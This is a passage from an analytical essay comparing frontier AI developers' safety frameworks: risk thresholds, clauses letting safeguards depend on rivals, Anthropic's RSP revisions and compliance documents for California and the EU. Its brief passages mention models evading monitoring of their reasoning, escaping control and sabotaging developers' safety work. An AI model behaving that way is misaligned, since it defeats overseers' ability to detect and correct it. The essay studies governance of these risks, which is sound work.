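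The company can also move the limit in less obvious ways. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic amended a footnote so that its ASL-3 security standard no longer had to withstand sophisticated insiders. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The public could see and dispute it because the standard named the attackers it covered. A similar change in how a company interprets "acceptable" would not appear in the text.

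### The case for qualitative thresholds

The companies have good reasons not to publish probabilities. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says developers created their frameworks because conventional risk management may not be adequate for some severe risks. A probability of disaster would rest almost entirely on judgement, for the reasons Koessler and colleagues gave. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing.

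OpenAI makes a related point, probably the best argument on the companies' side, that harms which have never happened may still require significant safeguards. Requiring a well-founded probability first could become a reason to do nothing, since critics of a safeguard could always say that the evidence was too thin. Capability thresholds avoid this problem. The three developers that strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse in 2025 might have waited if they had needed a probability estimate.

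Anthropic's experience also suggests that companies can set numerical rules that the science cannot support. Its first policy included a sixfold buffer so that its tests would warn the company well before a model became dangerous. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer. It said its techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough forecasts. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. The same facts could also support a larger buffer, since the company could not tell how close a model was to danger.

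A further argument is that a poor number is worse than none, because developers direct their effort at whatever it measures. For example, a developer could meet xAI's 1-in-20 limit by training its model to refuse the particular questions in the test set, without making the model any safer against a determined attacker.

These arguments are convincing against requiring a probability of disaster, but a criterion can be specific without one. The Code's security goal is qualitative, yet it specifies the number of outside attackers, their time and their budget. A company could similarly commit to releasing a model only if a team of biologists and experienced jailbreakers, working for a stated number of weeks, failed to get a usable protocol for a listed pathogen. This rule would not measure the chance of an attack, but an outside team could repeat the test and find that the company had failed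 it. OpenAI's efficacy thresholds could serve this purpose if the company published them before the tests.

The companies could object that a published criterion might show attackers which defences matter, as the Frontier Model Forum warned NIST, although withholding the pathogen list and the test questions would address most of that concern. They could also object that they cannot know in advance which safeguards a future model will need. Google DeepMind says that it may choose specific safeguards only when a model reaches a capability level. Waiting is reasonable for choosing a safeguard but less so for setting the standard it must meet. A company that sets the standard after it has built the model has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues warned.

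Capability thresholds are becoming harder to apply. In February 2026, while version 2.2 was still in force, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research. But it said that ruling the threshold out was becoming difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, although it had judged that its policy did not require the equivalent analysis. Koessler and colleagues recommended capability thresholds for their ease of measurement, but measurement becomes harder as models approach them.

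### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that its Astra model had reached that level in cybersecurity, but still linked to the April 2025 version.

OpenAI had said two weeks earlier that it was rewriting the framework because most of it dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, the company planned to involve outside organisations. The announcement also described a new monitoring system that should raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and uses about 20 per cent extra computing power. An auditor could verify both figures, so they could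 be useful in a safety framework, but neither indicates how much risk OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI's later statements suggest that its basic test will stay qualitative. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, it proposed structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, and said it was working on a framework to codify its practices. It treated full safety cases, of the kind Schuett and colleagues had recommended to NIST, as an aspiration. If OpenAI published such cases, outsiders could examine the reasons behind a judgement even without a numerical limit.

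OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes the company deciding at each stage of training and release whether its combined protections "are sufficient". It says that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, whereas version 2 makes the group responsible for assessing the safeguards on every deployment it covers. The use of "may" does not prove that the group has lost influence, because the post may simply be describing more decisions, many of them during training.

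OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, extended the approach to the whole industry. It proposed requiring developers to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each of a series of shared capability thresholds. OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has begun to publish its progress on that measure. It wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on how easily people can monitor a model, and says that interpreting the standards will require "some degree of judgment". The proposal would make it easier to check when a developer needs stronger safeguards, but it gives no figure for when those safeguards are good enough.

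## Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI considers rival models when it judges whether its safeguards are good enough, and several other developers reserve the option to do the same. The argument is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists. If people can get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, a company that refuses them mostly sends them to the rival, so its refusal prevents less harm than it appears to.

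This can reverse the result of the filter example. The filter cost $5 million a year and removed $2.5 million in expected loss, so ALARP with a disproportion factor of ten required it. Suppose 90 per cent of the misuse it stops would move to a rival's model and succeed there. The filter then removes only $250,000 in expected loss. It costs 20 times that amount, so ALARP no longer requires it.

| Share of blocked misuse that succeeds on a rival's model | Expected loss removed per year | Cost divided by gain |
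|---|---|---|
| None | $2.5 million | 2 |
| 50 per cent | $1.25 million | 4 |
| 80 per cent | $500,000 | 10 |
| 90 per cent | $250,000 | 20 |
| 99 per cent | $25,000 | 200 |

The share is very hard to measure because it depends on what would-be attackers would do after a refusal. At 80 per cent the filter is borderline, so a company that wanted to avoid the expense would only need to argue that the share is 85 per cent rather than 75.

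### The clauses at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework has a section on marginal risk, which covers cases where another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. To do so, it must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

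Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's statement that in such a case "we may adjust our requirements". The conditions address part of that criticism, because OpenAI could not quietly match a careless competitor. But they apply only to a formal adjustment. In its ordinary review of a model, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the "baseline risk" from rivals' dangerous models and any public evidence of how well the rivals protect them. When it does so, OpenAI has no duty to tell the public or to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI could therefore find its safeguards sufficient partly because of a rival's model without invoking the marginal-risk section.

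In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The clause will presumably remain in force until the company publishes its rewrite.

Meta built the same idea into its definition of danger. In version 1.1 of its framework, since replaced, Meta promised to stop development only of models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a competitor could have lifted that limit by releasing a model that could do the same, even if Meta's own model and safeguards had not changed. Meta also did not have to stay more protective than the competitor. It might still have classed its model as high risk and required safeguards before release, but that would depend on whether it measured "significant" help against a world that already had the competitor's model.

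Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to consider rivals' models and security, but it does not state how much weight they carry, so outsiders cannot tell how much a rival's conduct changed a decision.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had only a narrow exception for rivals. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI analysis, that the company could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Otherwise, it expected to stop training if its safety procedures could not keep up. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer, was that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case.

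The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. If Anthropic lowered them, it would invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the American government. The opening sentence of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate measures, and mentioned no exception.

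Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the commitment. For each capability threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do and, separately, what it recommends that the whole industry do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

For models that could help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic's commitments nearly match the industry recommendations. Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which are the filters, access controls and security measures it has applied to relevant models since May 2025, and it expects these to meet the industry recommendation. It also expects to meet the recommendation on sabotage by AI systems.

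Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations to the industry diverge for more dangerous models. If a model could help expert teams create weapons that do far more harm than past catastrophes, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across more uses. It recommends that the industry have a "strong argument" that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to get past the safeguards or steal the model, which would probably mean security near RAND's SL4. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends a strong argument that nobody, including states and the company's own chief executive, could use them to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's own plan at that level consists mostly of research projects, thorough logging, tests and published reports.

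An appendix covers competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as necessary in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which are roughly those that could automate AI research:

- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty lapses if it loses its significant lead.
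- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It must then match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk.

If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

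None of these commitments requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards, which is also when a company is most likely to argue that its own restraint would achieve little. Anthropic has instead committed to explaining a decision to go ahead. If it considers the industry's risk high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must publish what it knows about its competitors, how the comparison affected its judgement, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to press for regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the report needs approval from both Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees with a say in choosing directors.

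OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's about safeguards, though less strict about the explanation. OpenAI must keep its safeguards above the level of the competitor it cites, while Anthropic's only fixed minimum is its existing ASL-3 protections. If the filter in the example were part of those protections, Anthropic could not remove it on the grounds that a rival had none, but it could decline to add a new one.

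### Anthropic's reasons

The policy's central argument is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company paused development to build safeguards while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The company gave further reasons in its announcement. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade others of the danger, but its tests were rarely conclusive. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, though the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that it supported also had ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models came out before the trial ended. Governments had moved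 slowly, and the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to provide. RAND describes SL5, for instance, as "currently not possible". In a statement that Firstpost reported, Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

Anthropic's old commitment to pause was for exactly the case where it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Expecting that case to arise is a reason to drop the commitment only if pausing while rivals continued would make the world less safe.

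Williams and Freund report a more persuasive justification, which is that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The danger was real, since Anthropic had just called its ruling on Claude Opus 4.6 more subjective than it would like. But every threshold with costly consequences creates this incentive. Anthropic could instead have let someone outside the company decide whether a model had reached a threshold, which is close to what it recommends for the industry.

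### The debate over version 3.0

Williams and Freund at first reacted rather negatively to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause. They thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a company that breaks a public promise to stop attracts scrutiny and perhaps regulators. A pause would also have been a credible signal that the danger was serious, and they did not expect a report that admits to high risk but justifies deployment to have the same effect.

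Williams and Freund became more positive on closer study, mainly because version 3.0 requires Anthropic to publish two new kinds of document. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explain its decisions to go ahead. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists its safety goals. They thought that both would make the company more transparent and help to compensate for the lost commitment to pause. They also noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. Losing the commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and partly because the exception had always made the promise conditional.

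They compared three options: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it and using the exception, or dropping it and explaining why. Using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to claim that its marginal risk was small when it wasn't. They preferred the third.

They also identified the starting point as the most important practical change. Anthropic used to begin with strong future safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. The two arrangements could produce the same safeguards if everyone had perfect information. But Anthropic will often be unsure what its rivals are doing, and that uncertainty now favours weaker safeguards instead of stronger ones.

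In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi treats the change as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, maintains that the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake. Thezvi points out that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when the company made those commitments.

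Whether Anthropic broke a promise depends on how far a footnote can qualify a commitment. Since 2024, the policy's text had allowed Anthropic to weaken its safeguards because of rivals. But anyone who read the policy's first sentence would have thought the commitment firm, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct that impression. The complaint about trust is therefore fair, even though the defence based on the policy's wording is mostly accurate.

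They also argued that Anthropic's reasoning should have led it to campaign harder for regulation, since only binding rules solve a collective action problem. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved towards supporting such rules. In November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded outside evaluators, and would limit the speed of AI development. He still considered a halt "both infeasible and undesirable".

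### Revisions since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. In version 3.1, it stated that the appendix on competitors does not prevent the company from pausing in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic said this clarified what had always been true. The statement creates no duty to pause, but it makes it harder for the company to claim later that its policy gave it no reason to stop.

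Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust demand an external review of a risk report and approve the reviewers. This partly addressed another objection from Williams and Freund, that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework".

Both commitments to delay depend on the definition of "highly capable", which has changed more than once. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model qualified if it could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Under version 3.4 (2026), effective on 8 July, a model qualifies if it meets either of two tests. Either it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed (or Anthropic expects it to), plausibly because of automated research. The doubling is measured against the fastest sustained rate that Anthropic has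 seen without major help from AI.

Anthropic specified that steady progress would not count toward the threshold, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. It reasoned that such a trend might continue, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway acceleration. The definition is coherent, but it means AI could be doing a very large share of the research without triggering either commitment to delay.

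Anthropic had promised to share its full, unredacted risk reports with all staff who hold its regular clearance, but version 3.4 promises only to share them with at least 200 employees. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some material as reasons for the change. With fewer readers, fewer employees can object if the company bases its safeguards too heavily on what rivals do.

Anthropic calls the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap public but not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed one in October, about three months early. The goal was to build an internal method that would match all the participants in its public bounty programme combined at finding jailbreaks in its filters against biological and chemical weapons. This is some evidence that developers will work towards goals even without penalties for missing them, though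 Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result. The company also plans a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### When the argument holds

The argument that misuse would simply move to a rival's model is sound when that model is about as useful for the specific harm, the same people can get it, and its safeguards are clearly worse. The argument is strongest when the rival has published the weights, because nobody can then withdraw the model. It is weaker when the rival runs the model on its own servers, because the rival could add a filter at any time.

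A company with the most capable model can rarely argue that the model adds no risk. If its model gives better help with a weapon than any other, the company's filter prevents more harm, because blocked attackers have to use a less helpful model. A developer could lead in programming but not in biology, so it would have to compare its model with rivals' models separately for each danger. But a company that advertises a new frontier model as a large advance should have trouble showing that it adds no risk.

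The argument also fails for dangers that don't come from outsiders who could switch to a rival's product. If a company's own model sabotages its research or escapes its control, a rival's carelessness does not make that event less likely or less harmful, and the risk from the rival adds to the company's own.

Anthropic's argument about falling behind is different, and it could apply to loss of control. It depends on how a pause would affect other developers. Suppose Anthropic's next model carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe and a less careful rival's carried 1 in 500. A pause would remove Anthropic's risk while it lasted. It would do net harm only if it raised the rival's risk by more than 1 in 1,000, to over 3 in 1,000, for example because customers and researchers moved to the rival and sped it up. A long halt by a leading company might do this, but a delay of a few weeks probably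 would not. Anthropic made a short delay of this kind at the end of November, when it pushed back the early training of its next model by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

For the claim to hold, Anthropic's presence at the frontier must also reduce total risk. Amodei calls the mechanism a "Race to the Top", in which other companies copy responsible practices because job candidates, customers and the press reward them. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He admits that the effect is stronger if Anthropic leads, but that leading also speeds up the field.

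In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replied that this strategy induces rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety, and that the standard at the "top" is still badly inadequate. He added that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei accepts, though he thinks the effect would be smaller. Amodei's evidence is his own account of recruitment, which is better evidence that rivals take an interest in safety practices than that they become safer. Outsiders cannot check whether the strategy's benefits outweigh its harms, and any developer that thinks itself more responsible than the others could use the same reasoning.

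### How every company can lower its standard

The marginal argument can be correct for each company and still lead to a bad result for all of them. Suppose two companies have similar models, each with an expected loss of $5 million a year, and each could buy the $5 million filter. The two filters would stop the same attacks. As before, if only one company has a filter, 90 per cent of the misuse it blocks succeeds on the other company's model.

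| Companies with the filter | Total expected loss per year | Loss removed by the latest filter | Cost divided by gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 million | – | – |
| One | $9.75 million | $250,000 | 20 |
| Both | $5 million | $4.75 million | About 1 |

The tenfold test does not require either company to buy a filter first, because the first filter mostly moves attackers to the rival. Once one company has a filter, the test clearly requires the other to buy one, because attackers would then have nowhere else to go. If each waits for the other, neither buys a filter, and both can truthfully say that buying one alone would achieve little. Yet the two filters together would pass the test easily, since they would cost $10 million and save $5 million.

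A regulator could solve this by requiring both filters at once, so the calculation supports Anthropic's view that the best remedy is outside governance of all frontier developers. It gives less support to Anthropic's appendix. There, Anthropic commits to match careful competitors only when all of them are already careful, and if every company adopted that clause, each could wait for the others. The commitment that applies when Anthropic leads could end the waiting, since the leader would have to act first, but in a close race no company has a clear lead.

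OpenAI's conditions prevent the worst outcome, an endless exchange of cuts to safeguards, because a company that follows them must stay more protective than the rival it cites. But every company could still end up only slightly more protective than the least careful developer, even one that never promised anything. The condition on overall risk is also weak if companies apply it repeatedly. If each adjustment raised total risk by 5 per cent, a company might reasonably say that each increase was not meaningful, but after 15 adjustments the total would have more than doubled.

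A fixed reference date would stop that drift. OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, and since May 2026 Anthropic has used a similar one for new biological and chemical weapons, asking what a team could do with, for example, only the best AI models of 2023. But neither company uses a fixed date to decide how far it may weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's behaviour.

Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. OpenAI had adopted its clause ten months before Anthropic's 2026 policy, so the timing does not support blaming that policy alone. But Anthropic's wider exception of 2024 came before OpenAI's clause, so some copying is possible.

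### The opposite rule in transport

French railways apply a principle called GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as the best comparable system already in service. Ziosi and colleagues describe a related idea from risk-management standards, "globally at least equivalent", which lets a company accept an added risk if it has reduced risk by at least as much elsewhere.

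GAMAB compares a new product with the safest existing ones, while marginal risk compares it with the least safe. In the filter example, if a developer's most careful competitor had the filter, GAMAB would require the developer to have one too, or some other protection that made its model equally safe overall. One company's improvement would then raise the requirement for the rest, whereas under a marginal test one company's negligence can lower it.

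Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards is the closest of these clauses to the transport rule. It is weaker because it applies only where the cost is comparable and does not oblige Anthropic to hold a model back. The commitment to equal careful competitors does include delay, but it applies only if all of them are careful, whereas one good example is enough to trigger the railway rule.

The transport rule would not transfer perfectly to AI. A new train usually replaces an old one and carries passengers in much the same way, while a new AI model joins the existing ones and can do more, so keeping risk from rising would take better safeguards each time. Railways also have accident records to compare, whereas an AI developer would have to compare safeguards that its competitors mostly keep private, and Anthropic promises to match them only "as far as we can tell". The rule would stop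 a developer from using the worst existing protection as its benchmark, but it would not require improvement if the best were poor.

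## Documents written for regulators

The Code and a Californian law both call for large developers to have a written safety framework, regardless of what their rivals do. Anthropic and OpenAI have each responded with a document separate from their existing voluntary policy. Anthropic published its *Frontier Compliance Framework* on 19 December 2025, and OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026.

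California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines frontier models as those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold. Large developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework. The American think tank Brookings put the number of companies covered at five to eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

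California can fine a developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), though the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is at most 0.2 per cent of a covered company's yearly revenue, but it still gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that promised its filters would withstand thousands of hours of testing could be in breach if a jailbreaker defeated them in a weekend, while a breach would be much harder to prove if it had promised only "appropriate" filters.

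Writing a separate document for legal compliance lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in another document, where breaking them presumably wouldn't lead to a fine. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI gave this as its reason. Anthropic said its compliance framework would cover SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would continue to describe what it believes best practice should be. OpenAI drew nearly the same distinction between its new document and its Preparedness Framework.

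### The laws and the other companies

Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail its plans for complying with California's AI safety law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). By February 2026, Anthropic also listed New York's RAISE Act and the EU's codes of practice among the requirements that its public documents address. OpenAI names the Californian law and the EU Code.

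Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and Mistral don't need a second document if their existing frameworks contain what the law requires. Readers can't tell from a document's title whether it is a voluntary framework or was written for regulators. Microsoft's voluntary framework of February 2025 is also called the Frontier Governance Framework, according to the bibliography of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

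The existing frameworks would meet Measure 4.1 of the Code to different degrees. xAI sets a measurable limit on restricted queries, but that limit tracks how well a safeguard works, while the Code requires tiers based on what the model can do. Google DeepMind has capability levels, but its test for misuse is narrower than the Code's. Meta did not sign the Code and need not follow Measure 4.1, but it must still publish a framework in California. Mistral signed, so it must give the AI Office a framework for any model with systemic risk.

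### METR's template as a yardstick

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) turns the Code into a model document that a developer could adapt. The August version follows the final Code. In November, METR added California's requirements and a key showing which passages come from the Code, which from SB 53 and which from neither.

For each risk, the template defines tiers by what a model can do and lists the safeguards needed at each tier. It also sets out how the company decides whether the risk is acceptable and when it expects its models to reach higher tiers.

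METR's entry on chemical and biological weapons sets a specific threshold without using a probability. A model reaches the tier if it gives non-experts interactive, expert-level guidance that significantly improves their chances of making a weapon that could kill more than 100 people. METR ties this tier to Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three of the models whose developers strengthened safeguards as a precaution in 2025. A new model with similar scores on the relevant tests counts as reaching the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory trial, indicates otherwise.

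Before releasing such a model, the developer checks the identity of customers who want to use its advanced chemistry and biology abilities, monitors use, and filters questions and answers. It confirms that thousands of hours of testing fail to produce a universal jailbreak, a single method that generally gets past the safeguards. It does not publish the weights, so a company like Meta could not release an open model that reached this tier.

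The template is more useful for checking whether an answer is complete than whether it is safe. METR warns that the listed safeguards may not be sufficient for their tiers, and adds in the November version that it does not believe the framework reduces risk to acceptable levels. Some parts are placeholders for the developer to fill in.

### How OpenAI answers Measure 4.1

OpenAI's document serves as its full framework for California but only as a public summary of the one it maintains for the EU. Anything missing from the document could therefore be in the version for the AI Office.

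OpenAI sets three tiers each for cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In biology, Tiers 2 and 3 closely match the High and Critical levels of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI says it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, and it builds its safeguards mainly against biological and chemical threats.

OpenAI's document sets no tier for harmful manipulation, although the Code requires capability-based tiers for all four of its named risks and METR's template calls for a measurable tier for this one. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and argues that monitoring after release is a better defence than testing beforehand. That argument is reasonable for influence operations, which a company can detect from the behaviour of many accounts. It is weaker for the manipulation of a few powerful people, which METR's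 definition includes and OpenAI's examples leave out, because a handful of persuasive conversations might not look unusual to a monitoring system. A company could also define a tier and still rely mainly on monitoring once a model reached it.

The tiers for loss of control are "exploratory" too, except where they concern AI that improves itself. At Tier 2, a model can reliably evade several ways of detecting misbehaviour, including monitoring of its written reasoning. At Tier 3, monitoring cannot reliably show whether the model is evading human control. OpenAI does not say which safeguards would replace monitoring at that point. METR's template has a tier for models capable of sabotaging a developer's own safety work. For these models, it requires developers to limit AI agents' permissions, have humans approve high-stakes decisions, regularly search code and data for sabotage, and give public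 notice that a model has reached the tier, even if they have not released the model.

OpenAI describes how it would justify accepting a risk but does not publish a justification. It records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. This record is useful because the company can check it later. But Measure 4.1 also requires a signatory to justify its use of the tiers, and the document does not explain why a model below Tier 2, or one at Tier 2 with safeguards, would be acceptably safe.

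The safety margin is more concrete. OpenAI treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and prompts may bring out more. When it cannot rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it acts as if the model has. Those rules address later improvement and incomplete testing, two of the three errors that the Code's margin must cover. The document doesn't specify a margin for the third, that attackers get around the safeguards. In the filter example, OpenAI would treat the model as dangerous under its rules, but the rules don't specify whether to plan for a 1-in-20,000 or a 1-in-5,000 chance of disaster.

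The largest gap in OpenAI's document is in the safeguards. The Code requires a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier, but the document covers all risks and tiers in one general passage. There, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures, suited to a model's capabilities and the way OpenAI releases it, that bring risk to acceptable levels. The document describes what a Tier 3 model could do but not which safeguards OpenAI would apply to it.

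### Cyber offence, side by side

The difference is easiest to see for a single risk.

| | METR's template (August 2025) | OpenAI's document (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ability | Carries out damaging attacks alone, for no more than human experts would cost | Tier 2: gives small organisations substantial help, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Tier 3: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or runs novel attacks from a general goal |
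| Measurement | Solves, half the time, challenges that take a median expert eight hours | Performance levels set in advance but not published, then further evidence and an overall judgement |
| Protection of the weights | RAND's SL3, before development | Encryption, access controls, staff screening and monitoring, with no tier attached |
| Safeguards before release | Identity checks for advanced uses, monitoring and bans, refusal training, filters | "Appropriate" measures |
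| Date of the next tier | A section for an estimate | No estimate |

Under METR's template, a new model that solved 55 per cent of the eight-hour challenges, for example, would have reached the tier. Its developer should already have SL3 security, and must have identity checks, monitoring and filters in place before release. An outside team could repeat the test and dispute the result if it got 45 per cent, or check whether new customers have to prove who they are.

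OpenAI would compare the model's score with its own unpublished levels. A low score can help rule a tier out, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI would therefore also consider evidence such as expert testing before making a "holistic judgment" about whether the help was "substantial" for a small organisation. If OpenAI decided that it was, it would have to choose appropriate safeguards. A company could describe its decision in these words whether it added the $5 million filter or left it out.

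OpenAI's descriptions have the advantage of being closer to the harm. A set of challenges may measure skill at puzzles better than the ability to stay hidden in a defended network for weeks, which OpenAI includes in Tier 2. A developer could also train a model to do well on the challenges. METR itself suggests that developers may want further tiers based on how much a model helps human attackers. OpenAI could keep its descriptions and also publish the scores at which it presumes a model has reached a tier.

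Stronger models also seem to have overtaken both texts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. If Critical matches Tier 3 for cyber offence, as it does for biology, Astra is in the top tier of the May document. OpenAI would then need a fourth tier, because the Code requires at least one beyond a company's current models. Astra also seems to have passed METR's threshold, since a model that could break into hardened systems unaided would almost certainly solve half the eight-hour challenges.

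### Where the legal documents promise more, and less

OpenAI's legal document goes further than its Preparedness Framework. It counts a risk as severe if a single incident could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. It also covers manipulation, which OpenAI dropped from the Preparedness Framework's categories in April 2025, as Marchetti (2026) notes in *OpenAI Publishes Frontier Governance Framework Aligning with California and EU AI Regulations*.

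The lower threshold for severe harm may change little in practice, because the biology tiers are almost the same as before. A model that could help cause 60 deaths, but did not give novices meaningful help with a known biological or chemical threat, would pose a severe risk under the new definition and still be at Tier 1.

OpenAI also says it estimates both the probability and the severity of harm for every named risk except manipulation. The public version contains no figures, but a developer that has to write down a probability, even privately, can compare it with the one it wrote for its previous model.

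The document has no clause that lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards because a rival has none. That seems stricter than the Preparedness Framework, but OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices. The new document also doesn't stop the company from considering rivals when it decides what risk is acceptable.

In other respects, OpenAI promises less. The document applies only to models that meet the legal definitions, which depend partly on computing power, so a smaller model with dangerous abilities could fall outside it. It covers externally released models, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases", for the risk that they circumvent oversight. Its clearest prohibition is on deploying a model whose risk is unacceptable, whereas the Preparedness Framework and the Code also set conditions on continuing to develop a dangerous model.

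OpenAI's rules for updating reports are also slightly looser than METR's reading of the Code. Under both, a company can skip the six-monthly update if a more capable model is due within a month or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. METR's template also allows skipping it if the model's capabilities, tendencies and circumstances of use have not changed, while OpenAI mentions only capabilities. OpenAI would still update its report for new uses of a model, but only if it noticed that they had materially increased the risk.

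Anthropic's compliance framework covers more risks than its voluntary policy. The framework addresses cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI, loss of control and harmful manipulation (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic did not list manipulation when it announced the framework in December, and the Code is a likely reason for the addition. The voluntary policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. Williams and Freund noticed that Anthropic had removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from version 3.0 of the policy without explanation.

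Anthropic says the compliance framework sorts models into tiers and sets out how the company approaches safeguards, protects model weights and responds to incidents. In describing the framework, the company does not explain what would make a risk acceptable. This matters more for Anthropic than for OpenAI because Anthropic has abandoned its voluntary promise on that point.

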